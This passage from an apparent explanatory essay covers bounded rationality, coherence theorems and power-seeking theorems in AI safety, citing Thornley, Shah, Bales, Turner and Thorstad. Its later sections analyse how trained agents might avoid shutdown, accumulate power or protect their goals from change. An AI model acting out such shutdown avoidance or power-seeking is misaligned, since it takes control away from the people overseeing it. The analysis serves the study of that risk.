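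If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Col knows that Row is rational, and both betray from then on, so Row has a reputation to protect. With *n* rounds left, betraying Col gains Row at most 1.5 now and nothing afterwards. By cooperating, Row loses at most 1 now, and Kreps and colleagues prove that the remaining rounds are then worth at least 0.1(*n* − 2) − 4.5. Cooperating is therefore better if *n* is above 72. They conclude that neither player betrays the other before the last 73 rounds in any equilibrium the players could not jointly improve on. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10% doubt is thus enough to produce at least 927 rounds of cooperation, when there would be none under complete certainty.

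How small a doubt can be and still guarantee some cooperation depends on the length of the game. With a doubt of 1%, the guarantee covers all but the last 703 rounds, which is most of a game of 10,000 rounds but none of a game of 500. These bounds are very loose. If Col were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, betrayal would make sense only in the last round, but the formula still allows it in the last ten.

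Whether players cooperate also depends on the kind of doubt. If only one player's payoffs are in question (perhaps she enjoys cooperating), the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. If the doubt is instead about whether Row is a tit-for-tat player, hardly any real doubt is needed for cooperation. Col can know that Row is rational, and Row can know that Col knows, as long as Col isn't sure that Row knows it. Row then keeps pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and Col pretends to believe it.

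Uncertainty about when the game will end can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* finds that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and reported that it seemed to predict their behaviour well. The model without uncertainty is simpler, but it wrongly predicts that people will never cooperate.

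### Professor Procrastinate

An agent can also be close to ideal by doing most of what the ideal agent would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard problem case, which the philosopher Holly Smith introduced in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, she gets an excellent job, worth 10. If he declines, she finds a worse reviewer and gets a worse job, worth 5. If he accepts but doesn't write the review, she gets no job, worth 0. In fact, he would never write it if he accepted.

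An ideal professor would accept and then write. If Procrastinate accepts but doesn't write, he produces the worst of the three results. Possibilists nevertheless think that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists think that he ought to decline, because he would not in fact write if he accepted. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 defence of actualism. Jackson and Pargetter admit that their view has an odd consequence, which is that Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, although he cannot do both. They reply that he can still do everything he ought to do, because if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would accept and not write, and so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

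Unlike the e-mail game, this example has no jump at the ideal. If Procrastinate would write the review with probability *p*, accepting is worth 10*p*, which is better than declining whenever *p* is above a half. A professor who is 95% reliable should therefore accept, as an ideal one would. But someone who is nearly reliable at each step may be unreliable overall. If the job takes fourteen steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins it, the chance of finishing is about 49% and he should decline. The same problem arises whether the failures are moral or due to a lack of knowledge or skill.

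The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made the general point in 1956, in what they called the theory of the second best. If the best outcome depends on several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually benefits customers because competing firms produce more. But if the product pollutes and the government cannot limit the pollution, the extra production may do more harm than good. Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that one cannot assume a partial improvement will help, although it may.

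### Moving towards coherent beliefs

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that degrees of belief are a case where partial improvement helps. Liz Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, illustrates this by contrasting getting a dream job with learning a language. The second-best candidate for the job gets nothing, but someone who half learns a language gets much of the benefit. Staffel thinks rational belief is more like learning a language.

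Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. His credences are incoherent because they should add up to 1. He would think 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and the same for tails. A bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for 40 cents and collect a dollar however the coin landed. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The table shows what happens as Joshua raises both credences towards the nearest coherent pair. Its measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors.

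| Credence in heads and in tails | Inaccuracy, however the coin lands | Guaranteed loss per dollar at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every step helps on both measures. But Staffel claims only that *some* route towards coherence is guaranteed to help. Joshua could also become coherent by raising only his credence in heads, to 0.8. If the coin then landed tails, his inaccuracy would rise from 0.68 to 1.28.

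Konek objects that avoiding Dutch books is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has only a 20% chance of landing heads. He can choose a safe bet, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or a risky one, which pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the risky bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he becomes immune to Dutch books but makes a worse decision, picking the safe bet, which is worth 3.8 on average. He should instead keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

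Konek thinks that Staffel's strategy can survive this problem. If she measures practical value by how well credences guide choices across many possible bets, and this measure is similar enough to her measure of accuracy, some way of becoming more coherent is again guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. Babic raises a different problem. An incoherent agent who updates on evidence by Bayes' rule can become less coherent, depending on the evidence, so luck may partly determine whether one such agent counts as more rational than another.

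Staffel's result solves the second-best problem for one kind of improvement, under stated measures. It doesn't settle which route Joshua should take, and Staffel says her theory is meant for evaluating thinkers, not advising them. Jackson found this disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers.

### Promises about the limit

No real reasoner can be perfectly coherent, because that takes logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who has worked out the digit can therefore make a Dutch book against someone who hasn't. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced this standard with one that a computer program can meet.

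"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.5 lets anyone buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proven statements. Traders look for mistakes in the prices, but they may only use strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

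Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch why the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60. By similar arguments, the final prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns many patterns long before it can prove them. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to each distant digit being a 7.

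This takes a great deal of computation. The main theorem guarantees only that a program can calculate the prices, with no limit on how long a day's prices may take. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not use its resources efficiently or select what to reason about, and that the known bounds on how quickly its good properties appear are poor. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

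The definition also doesn't guarantee anything about the prices on a particular day. Suppose someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers. It would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a million days of bad prices. So an engineer who had run one for a million days couldn't conclude from the definition alone that today's prices were any good. A particular algorithm might do much better, but someone would have to prove or test that separately.

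For safety, how an agent behaves before the limit may be all that matters. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, designed a learning agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. He proved, under certain assumptions, that in the limit the agent would not seek power outside the room. He suspected that this was true for its whole lifetime, but had not proved it. One commenter thought such results were easier to get than they look, because a bad model of the world loses credibility each time it makes a wrong prediction, so it can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. That is reassuring only if all of those mistakes can be reversed. Cohen replied that he had chosen a design whose proof did not rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime.

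### Idealisations that remove the subject

The philosopher C. A. Hooker distinguished purely quantitative idealisations, which a theorist can reverse by putting the missing quantity back, from degenerate ones, which remove structure that the theory needs. This distinction helps to explain why some of these results change gradually and others abruptly. Ignoring air resistance when timing a pendulum is reversible, because a little air needs only a small correction. Assuming perfect e-mail is degenerate. If no message ever gets lost, the exchange never ends, so Lizzi has no last message to worry about, but making the system even slightly unreliable brings the whole worry back.

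Hooker read Cherniak's work on minimal rationality as showing that traditional theories of rationality are degenerate in this sense. A theorist who starts from an unlimited agent and simply slows it down has no account of how the agent should choose what to think about, what to remember or which contradictions to leave unresolved.

Whether Hooker's label applies seems to me to depend on the question as well as the idealisation. In the sampling example from the last section, free computation looks reversible if we ask which option the agent will pick, since a tiny penalty per sample hardly affects the choice. But if we ask when the agent should stop sampling, there is no ideal answer for nearly ideal agents to approach, because the ideal agent never has a reason to stop.

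Enough idealisation may even leave an agent unable to choose. In *Why the angels cannot choose*, Alexander (2012) proves that an ideal agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, which he considers arguably natural, must be indifferent between all the members of entire families of goods, and so cannot choose among them. The agent could still pick one at random, and a theorist who dislikes the result can reject one of the conditions. But the proof means that the question of what an ideally rational agent would choose has no definite answer until somebody says exactly how ideal the agent is, and under Alexander's conditions the answer is sometimes that it has no preference.

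## What coherence theorems prove about agents that avoid sure losses

Alexander's proof starts from conditions on an agent's preferences, as does the best-known theorem about ideal agents, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They showed that an agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser if its preferences meet the four conditions that Beck and Jahn assessed. AI safety researchers call this and several related results coherence theorems. Some use them to argue that capable AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers, because agents that break the conditions lose things they value and capable systems will avoid such losses. If this is right, real agents will grow more like the idealised model as they improve, even if nobody designs them that way.

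### The four conditions

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. It is indifferent between them if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
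|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Its comparisons line up in a single order |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any *p* between 0 and 1 | Adding the same third lottery to both changes nothing |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z, for some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 | Nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else |

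An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* over outcomes such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high for X as for Y. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale.

To see how the proof works, suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book. By completeness and continuity, the agent values the bicycle the same as some gamble between the holiday and the book, say one with a 60% chance of the holiday. By independence, we can replace the bicycle with that gamble inside any other lottery. A coin toss between the bicycle and the book is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the holiday, and by transitivity the agent must prefer it to a 25% chance. We can reduce every lottery over the three prizes to a chance of the holiday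 in the same way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility if we set *u* to 1 for the holiday, 0.6 for the bicycle and 0 for the book.

This proof does not involve losses. It shows what follows if an agent meets the conditions, but not why an agent should meet them.

### Three coins poorer

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will always pay a coin to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea and ten coins, after three swaps it has tea again and seven coins.

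| Swap | Drink afterwards | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Tea | 10 |
| Tea for coffee | Coffee | 9 |
| Coffee for cocoa | Cocoa | 8 |
| Cocoa for tea | Tea | 7 |

The agent now has the drink it began with and three fewer coins. Its strategy was *dominated*, because refusing every offer would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that only expected utility maximisers are safe from such losses. Yudkowsky developed the argument, notably in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In its best form it doesn't require an AI system to calculate utilities or to be free of mistakes:

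1. Breaking the conditions leads to waste that the agent would recognise as waste by its own standards.
2. Training, competition and the agent's own efforts to improve itself all tend to remove waste.
3. In a system much more capable than people, this process will have removed any waste that people could spot, because the system could have spotted it too.
4. People therefore cannot do better than to predict such a system's behaviour as that of an expected utility maximiser.

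Yudkowsky also points out that many theorems with quite different starting points lead to the same mathematical structure, and that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. This argument resembles robustness analysis, which checks whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change. The argument is persuasive only if the theorems do in fact make different assumptions.

### What the theorems have in common

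The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid the risk of pursuing a dominated strategy.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that meet the four conditions fit an expected utility maximiser | It has no link to dominated strategies |
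| Savage | The same for a different set of conditions, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | As above |
| Dutch book arguments | Credences that break the laws of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | As above |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

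The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent who avoids dominated options must act like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose a stallholder can sell umbrellas, which earn 3 in wet weather and 0 in dry, ice cream, which earns 0 in wet weather and 3 in dry, or newspapers, which earn 1 in either. Tossing a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream earns 1.5 on average whatever the weather, so selling newspapers is dominated. An expected utility maximiser would never sell newspapers either. If the chance of rain is *p*, umbrellas are worth 3*p* and ice cream 3(1 − *p*), and one of these is always at least 1.5, while newspapers are worth only 1. But the example assumes that every result has a numerical value, and a stallholder who could not compare some of the results would have no such values.

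Shah disputed the title and offered a small theorem in the comments about an agent with a fixed price for every possible swap. If no round trip of swaps costs such an agent money, and it will pay to go from tea to coffee and from coffee to cocoa, then it must demand payment to go from cocoa back to tea. Otherwise the three swaps would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out circular preferences. An agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, but cannot compare tea with cocoa, violates transitivity without having circular preferences. Shah's theorem does not cover this agent, because an agent with a price for every swap can compare everything. The two mostly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

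### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, so having to choose doesn't guarantee complete preferences. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent would take the egg if it came with a dollar, because any improvement breaks a tie. Someone who finds the two hard to compare may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and a single one violates completeness.

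Such an agent can lose money through a series of swaps, but its preferences don't force it to make them. Suppose it owns the egg and the dollar. It has a gap between that pair and the album, and another between the album and the egg alone. It may swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg, and so lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley suggests that the agent avoid this by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down.

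| The agent's past | Offer | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It gave up the egg and the dollar for the album | The egg alone, for the album | It refuses, because the egg alone is worse than what it gave up |
| It has always owned the album | The egg alone, for the album | It may accept or refuse |

The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and would not have turned A down.

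Thornley thus gives up completeness but keeps foresight and transitive strict preferences. The agent must also remember what it has refused, so an AI agent whose runtime deletes old records may not be able to follow the rule. The table's two rows have the same second column but different permitted choices, which is impossible for a standard expected utility maximiser with strict preferences over outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes such a maximiser as choosing by a fixed ranking of what lies ahead and ignoring its past choices.

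Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory so that it is useful to people who have them. It is harder to say whether a powerful machine would have incomplete preferences. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system that has them, and Thornley answered that he was working on it.

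### Would the gaps close by themselves?

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell argue that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. They picture such a system as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the system rejects any trade that makes a member worse off.

The committee's members might all do better if they agreed beforehand to give up their vetoes. Suppose there are two members, and one of two offers will arrive, each with a probability of one half. The first offer gives member 1 a gain of 3 and member 2 a loss of 1, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee rejects whichever offer comes, and each member gets 0. If the members agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

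A single agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would choose the same agreement. More generally, if the committee can randomise, any agreement that cannot be improved for one member without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is the same mathematics as in the complete class theorem, with committee members in place of wet and dry weather.

Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one way of deciding, a short-sighted veto. A system that looks ahead and follows Thornley's rule can avoid the album trap without such a contract. Looking ahead is also enough in the committee example, because the agent can see that a plan to accept either offer is better for both members than a plan to refuse both offers.

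That agreement leaves the committee largely free to choose how to weigh one member's interests against the other's. Accepting both offers maximises the weighted sum whenever member 1's share of the weight is between a quarter and three quarters. The committee could act as though the share were 0.3 this week and 0.7 next week without making a mistake in either week taken alone. It would need constant weights only if it made a single agreement covering everything it might ever face. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is much stronger for an agent that can make such an agreement, but the agent would need something like Savage's complete "grand world" table to do so.

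Some researchers want agents to keep incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an assistant which learns what people want has to allow for options those people can't compare. They would also drop continuity, so that an instruction to shut down has absolute priority over the task. With ordinary utilities, a penalty of 1,000 for ignoring the instruction is outweighed if the rest of the task is worth 1,001. These researchers treat violating the theorems' conditions as a safety feature, so an argument that training will remove the violations is also a reason to think the feature may not last.

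### Any behaviour at all

Shah's main objection accepts that a capable agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, and holds that this predicts nothing. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, defines a utility function for any policy whatever:

```
U(h, a) = 1  if the policy takes action a after history h
U(h, a) = 0  otherwise
```

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Nobody can exploit it either, since it isn't trying to keep anything.

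The same method works for the agent with the drinks. If it values coffee in the first round, cocoa in the second and tea in the third, it bought what it wanted each time, and its preferences are not circular. People can reasonably do this too. A tourist who pays for a round trip ends up where she started with less money, but she got the trip she wanted.

Thornley holds that an agent with a preferential gap cannot be an expected utility maximiser, while under Shah's construction everything is one. They can both be right because they apply the theorem to different things. Thornley's agent has preferences over outcomes, such as owning the egg, and no utility function over those outcomes fits them. Shah keeps all four conditions but defines utility over whole histories, including which offers the agent refused, and some utility function of that kind always fits.

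Shah has since agreed that the claim has content if we know what a system would do in situations it never meets, because its choices between gambles could then conflict. He still thinks that coherence alone, without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, cannot show that AI is dangerous. Many of the familiar dangers, including the pursuit of power (which other theorems address), come from agents that pursue goals in the outside world. Shah thinks people may well build such agents, but for practical reasons unrelated to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

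One reviewer of Shah's essay thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On this reading, Yudkowsky argued only that *if* an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. That claim is easier to defend, but we can no longer use it to predict whether an AI system will have goals.

### What training would remove

A defender of the original argument replied to Shah that training supplies the missing step. Most reinforcement learning scores a system on results, so a system that spends coins on circular trades scores lower, and training removes the habit. A system could in principle value circular trades for their own sake, but training would remove that preference too. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a link between coherence and goals against Shah, describing it as a pressure on AI systems rather than a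 logical guarantee.

This reply keeps the restriction to outcomes, which Shah dropped, and bases it on a fact about how developers train AI. But the argument now relies on selection, so it doesn't cover every capable agent as a theorem would. Selection removes only faults that lower a system's score in situations that actually arise. If a system meets the three-coin money pump once in 10,000 training episodes, its circular preferences lower its average score by 0.0003 coins per episode, so training could easily leave them in place.

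Adam Bales, one of the three philosophers who defended incomplete preferences in 2013, has since examined whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation, and he doubts that it would do so completely. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows about the agent's weakness, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. Meeting the four coherence conditions would also give little protection, because real exploiters usually rely on lies, threats or better information.

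Making a system avoid every possible money pump also takes effort that developers could use to improve it in other ways, and behaving exactly like an expected utility maximiser across a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. A system that designs its own successor may even prefer to pass on its circular preferences. Suppose the agent with the drinks builds a successor that consistently ranks cocoa first, coffee second and tea last. The successor will pay to swap tea for cocoa, but its maker prefers tea to cocoa and will see this as paying for a worse drink.

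Bales points to company boards as evidence that successful organisations can tolerate incoherence. Suppose three directors rank three projects as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On some boards, a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Boards vote like this in highly competitive markets, and nobody seems to exploit the cycle to take their money. Many boards don't allow members to reopen a question they have just settled, which stops the cycle in much the same way as Thornley's rule, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But it still supports Thornley's point that an agent can avoid the losses without acquiring the preferences of an expected utility maximiser.

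The argument for continuity has a separate problem. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offered money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but Bales notes that the one for continuity doesn't end in a sure loss. It shows only that an agent which violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. That may be unwise, but the agent does get a lower risk in return. The shutdown priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose would raise a similar difficulty if it applied to risks as well as certainties, because a robot might then abandon any task to make disobedience very slightly less likely.

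Bales makes a weaker prediction, that pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI systems *towards* expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that are common or where someone is likely to exploit them. He would use expected utility as one model among several, and he agrees with Shah that it yields predictions only after someone has narrowed down the utility functions. Tarsney is also sceptical of the selection argument, although he adopts expected utility as the standard assumption in his own work on power. Experiments on whether language models have consistent preferences bear on how strong this pressure is.

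Reinforcement learning creates a more direct pressure towards completeness than a money pump does, because the developer's reward is a number and numbers are always comparable. If the album earns a reward of 5 and the egg 4, a system that picks between them at random gets 4.5 on average, and training will push it towards always taking the album. Some of that ranking may be an artefact of the training data. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Benavoli and colleagues point out that people usually have to pick one even when they find the two incomparable. They may pick the other if they are shown the same pair again. A reward model trained on those choices will still score each answer, so the system that learns from it may acquire a complete ranking that none of the people had.

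## What power-seeking theorems say about trained AI systems

An agent could meet every coherence condition and still want anything at all. Some theorists think we can still predict part of its behaviour, because certain means help with almost any goal. A robot that is switched off can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or prove theorems. Omohundro developed this idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources, better thinking and protecting one's present goals from change. Many writers now treat these as forms of power.

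Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that have been run together. The first is that power would help with most goals. The second is that most intelligent agents will pursue it, which doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim, which the argument that AI could be catastrophic needs, is stronger. It holds that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The power-seeking theorems mostly concern the first claim.

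### Three chances in four

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or go through a door. Switching off leads to one outcome, while the door leads to a choice of three. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are behind the door, so an agent that always picks the best outcome will go through the door with probability 3/4.

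Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four outcomes. The 10 goes to an outcome behind the door in 18 of them and to switching off in the other 6.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

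```
POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]
```

*V\** is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. Standing in the doorway, with three lasting outcomes to choose from, has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

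One of the main results compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that, after some states swap labels, everything the agent could do after the first action is also possible after the second. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the second action as favour the first. Another result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids ending up in any particular state if it could settle in several others. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of other endings.

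The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, and the doorway is no more likely than the switched-off state to have the higher reward.

The option with more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to three final destinations and the other leads more directly to two of those three. With evenly spread rewards and a patient agent, the first road has more power (0.75 versus 0.67), but it is the better road only one time in three, when the destination only it reaches is the best.

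### Checking the assumptions against a trained network

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and one of their examples shows why this matters. An agent chooses between two rooms. The left room has two exits, and half of the agent's possible actions lead to each. The right room has three exits, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With evenly spread rewards, an optimal agent has a power of 0.75 in the right room and 0.67 in the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only one exit in the right room, so its power there is 0.5 in practice. To gain power it should go left, but the theorem would predict that it goes right.

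The theory also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. This can reverse the prediction. Suppose that 98% of the time, training makes an agent prefer to switch off when asked, and the other 2% of the time it leaves the agent's values effectively random. The agent then goes through the door only 1.5% of the time, even though three quarters of all rearrangements favour the door. The theorem does not explain the 2%, which is what an engineer would mainly want to understand.

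Thorstad supports this point with the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing. He gives a high value to helping her and low values to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those four values would give the high value to a crime, but this doesn't mean that he came close to being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous. He thinks the same applies to AI systems that can learn values reasonably well from reasonably good training. Critics of AI development dispute this claim about training, but the theorem gives no evidence against it.

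Finally, the optimal agent knows how its environment works and can see which state it is in, while an AI agent on the internet sees only a few pages and files at a time. The modeller also has to decide what counts as a separate state. Thorstad uses this choice to replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a group of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has five states and the door still leads to three outcomes, the best of the eight is in Dreamland five times in eight, so the theorem now predicts that most agents will go there and stay.

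If that prediction were right, the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. The more natural reply is that a capable agent would see little difference between the sheep and give all five states the same value, in which case the door would again be the better option three times in four. But then the number of states is not what matters. To apply the theorem, we have to know which differences between outcomes the agent cares about, which requires some knowledge of its goals.

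### Is reward what the agent wants?

Even if we knew the exact reward function that developers used, we might not know what goals the trained network has. Turner argued this in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". A reinforcement learning algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters. This affects how the network will behave in new situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. On this view, we need at least one further argument to get from a result about what most reward functions make optimal to a conclusion about what most training runs produce.

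In the original paper, Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, but said that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which can apply to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever a setting leads to death, some rearrangement of that setting leads to survival. If each deadly setting has *n* such rearrangements, and the resulting settings are all different, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

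For example, suppose that Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If he picks the outcome he values most, he survives in four of the six possible orders. The result doesn't require him to maximise anything, though. A Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two times in three, and he counts as retargetable too, although he has no goals. "Tending to seek power" in this sense is a pattern in behaviour and need not involve a motive.

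The condition does exclude agents that always do the same thing and agents too incompetent to be redirected. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore several rooms, with a key in the first room and a sword further on. If it stays for the key because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards will send it out to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is useful largely because it can train agents for many different tasks. They thought reinforcement learning agents in 2022 were harmless in this respect only because they could not learn such complicated plans, which becomes less reassuring as agents improve.

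The prediction can reverse depending on whether the settings assign values to actions or to final outcomes. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions. Suppose four of them lead to death and only climbing down a ladder leads to safety. A procedure that assigns values to actions will choose one of the four deadly ones under most settings, because there are more of them. One that assigns values to final outcomes will usually climb down, because survival leads to more outcomes. So to predict what a trained network will do, we first need to know whether training has given it preferences over outcomes or just habits of action. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are less concerning in the second case, though such systems would also be less useful.

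### Goals that fit the training

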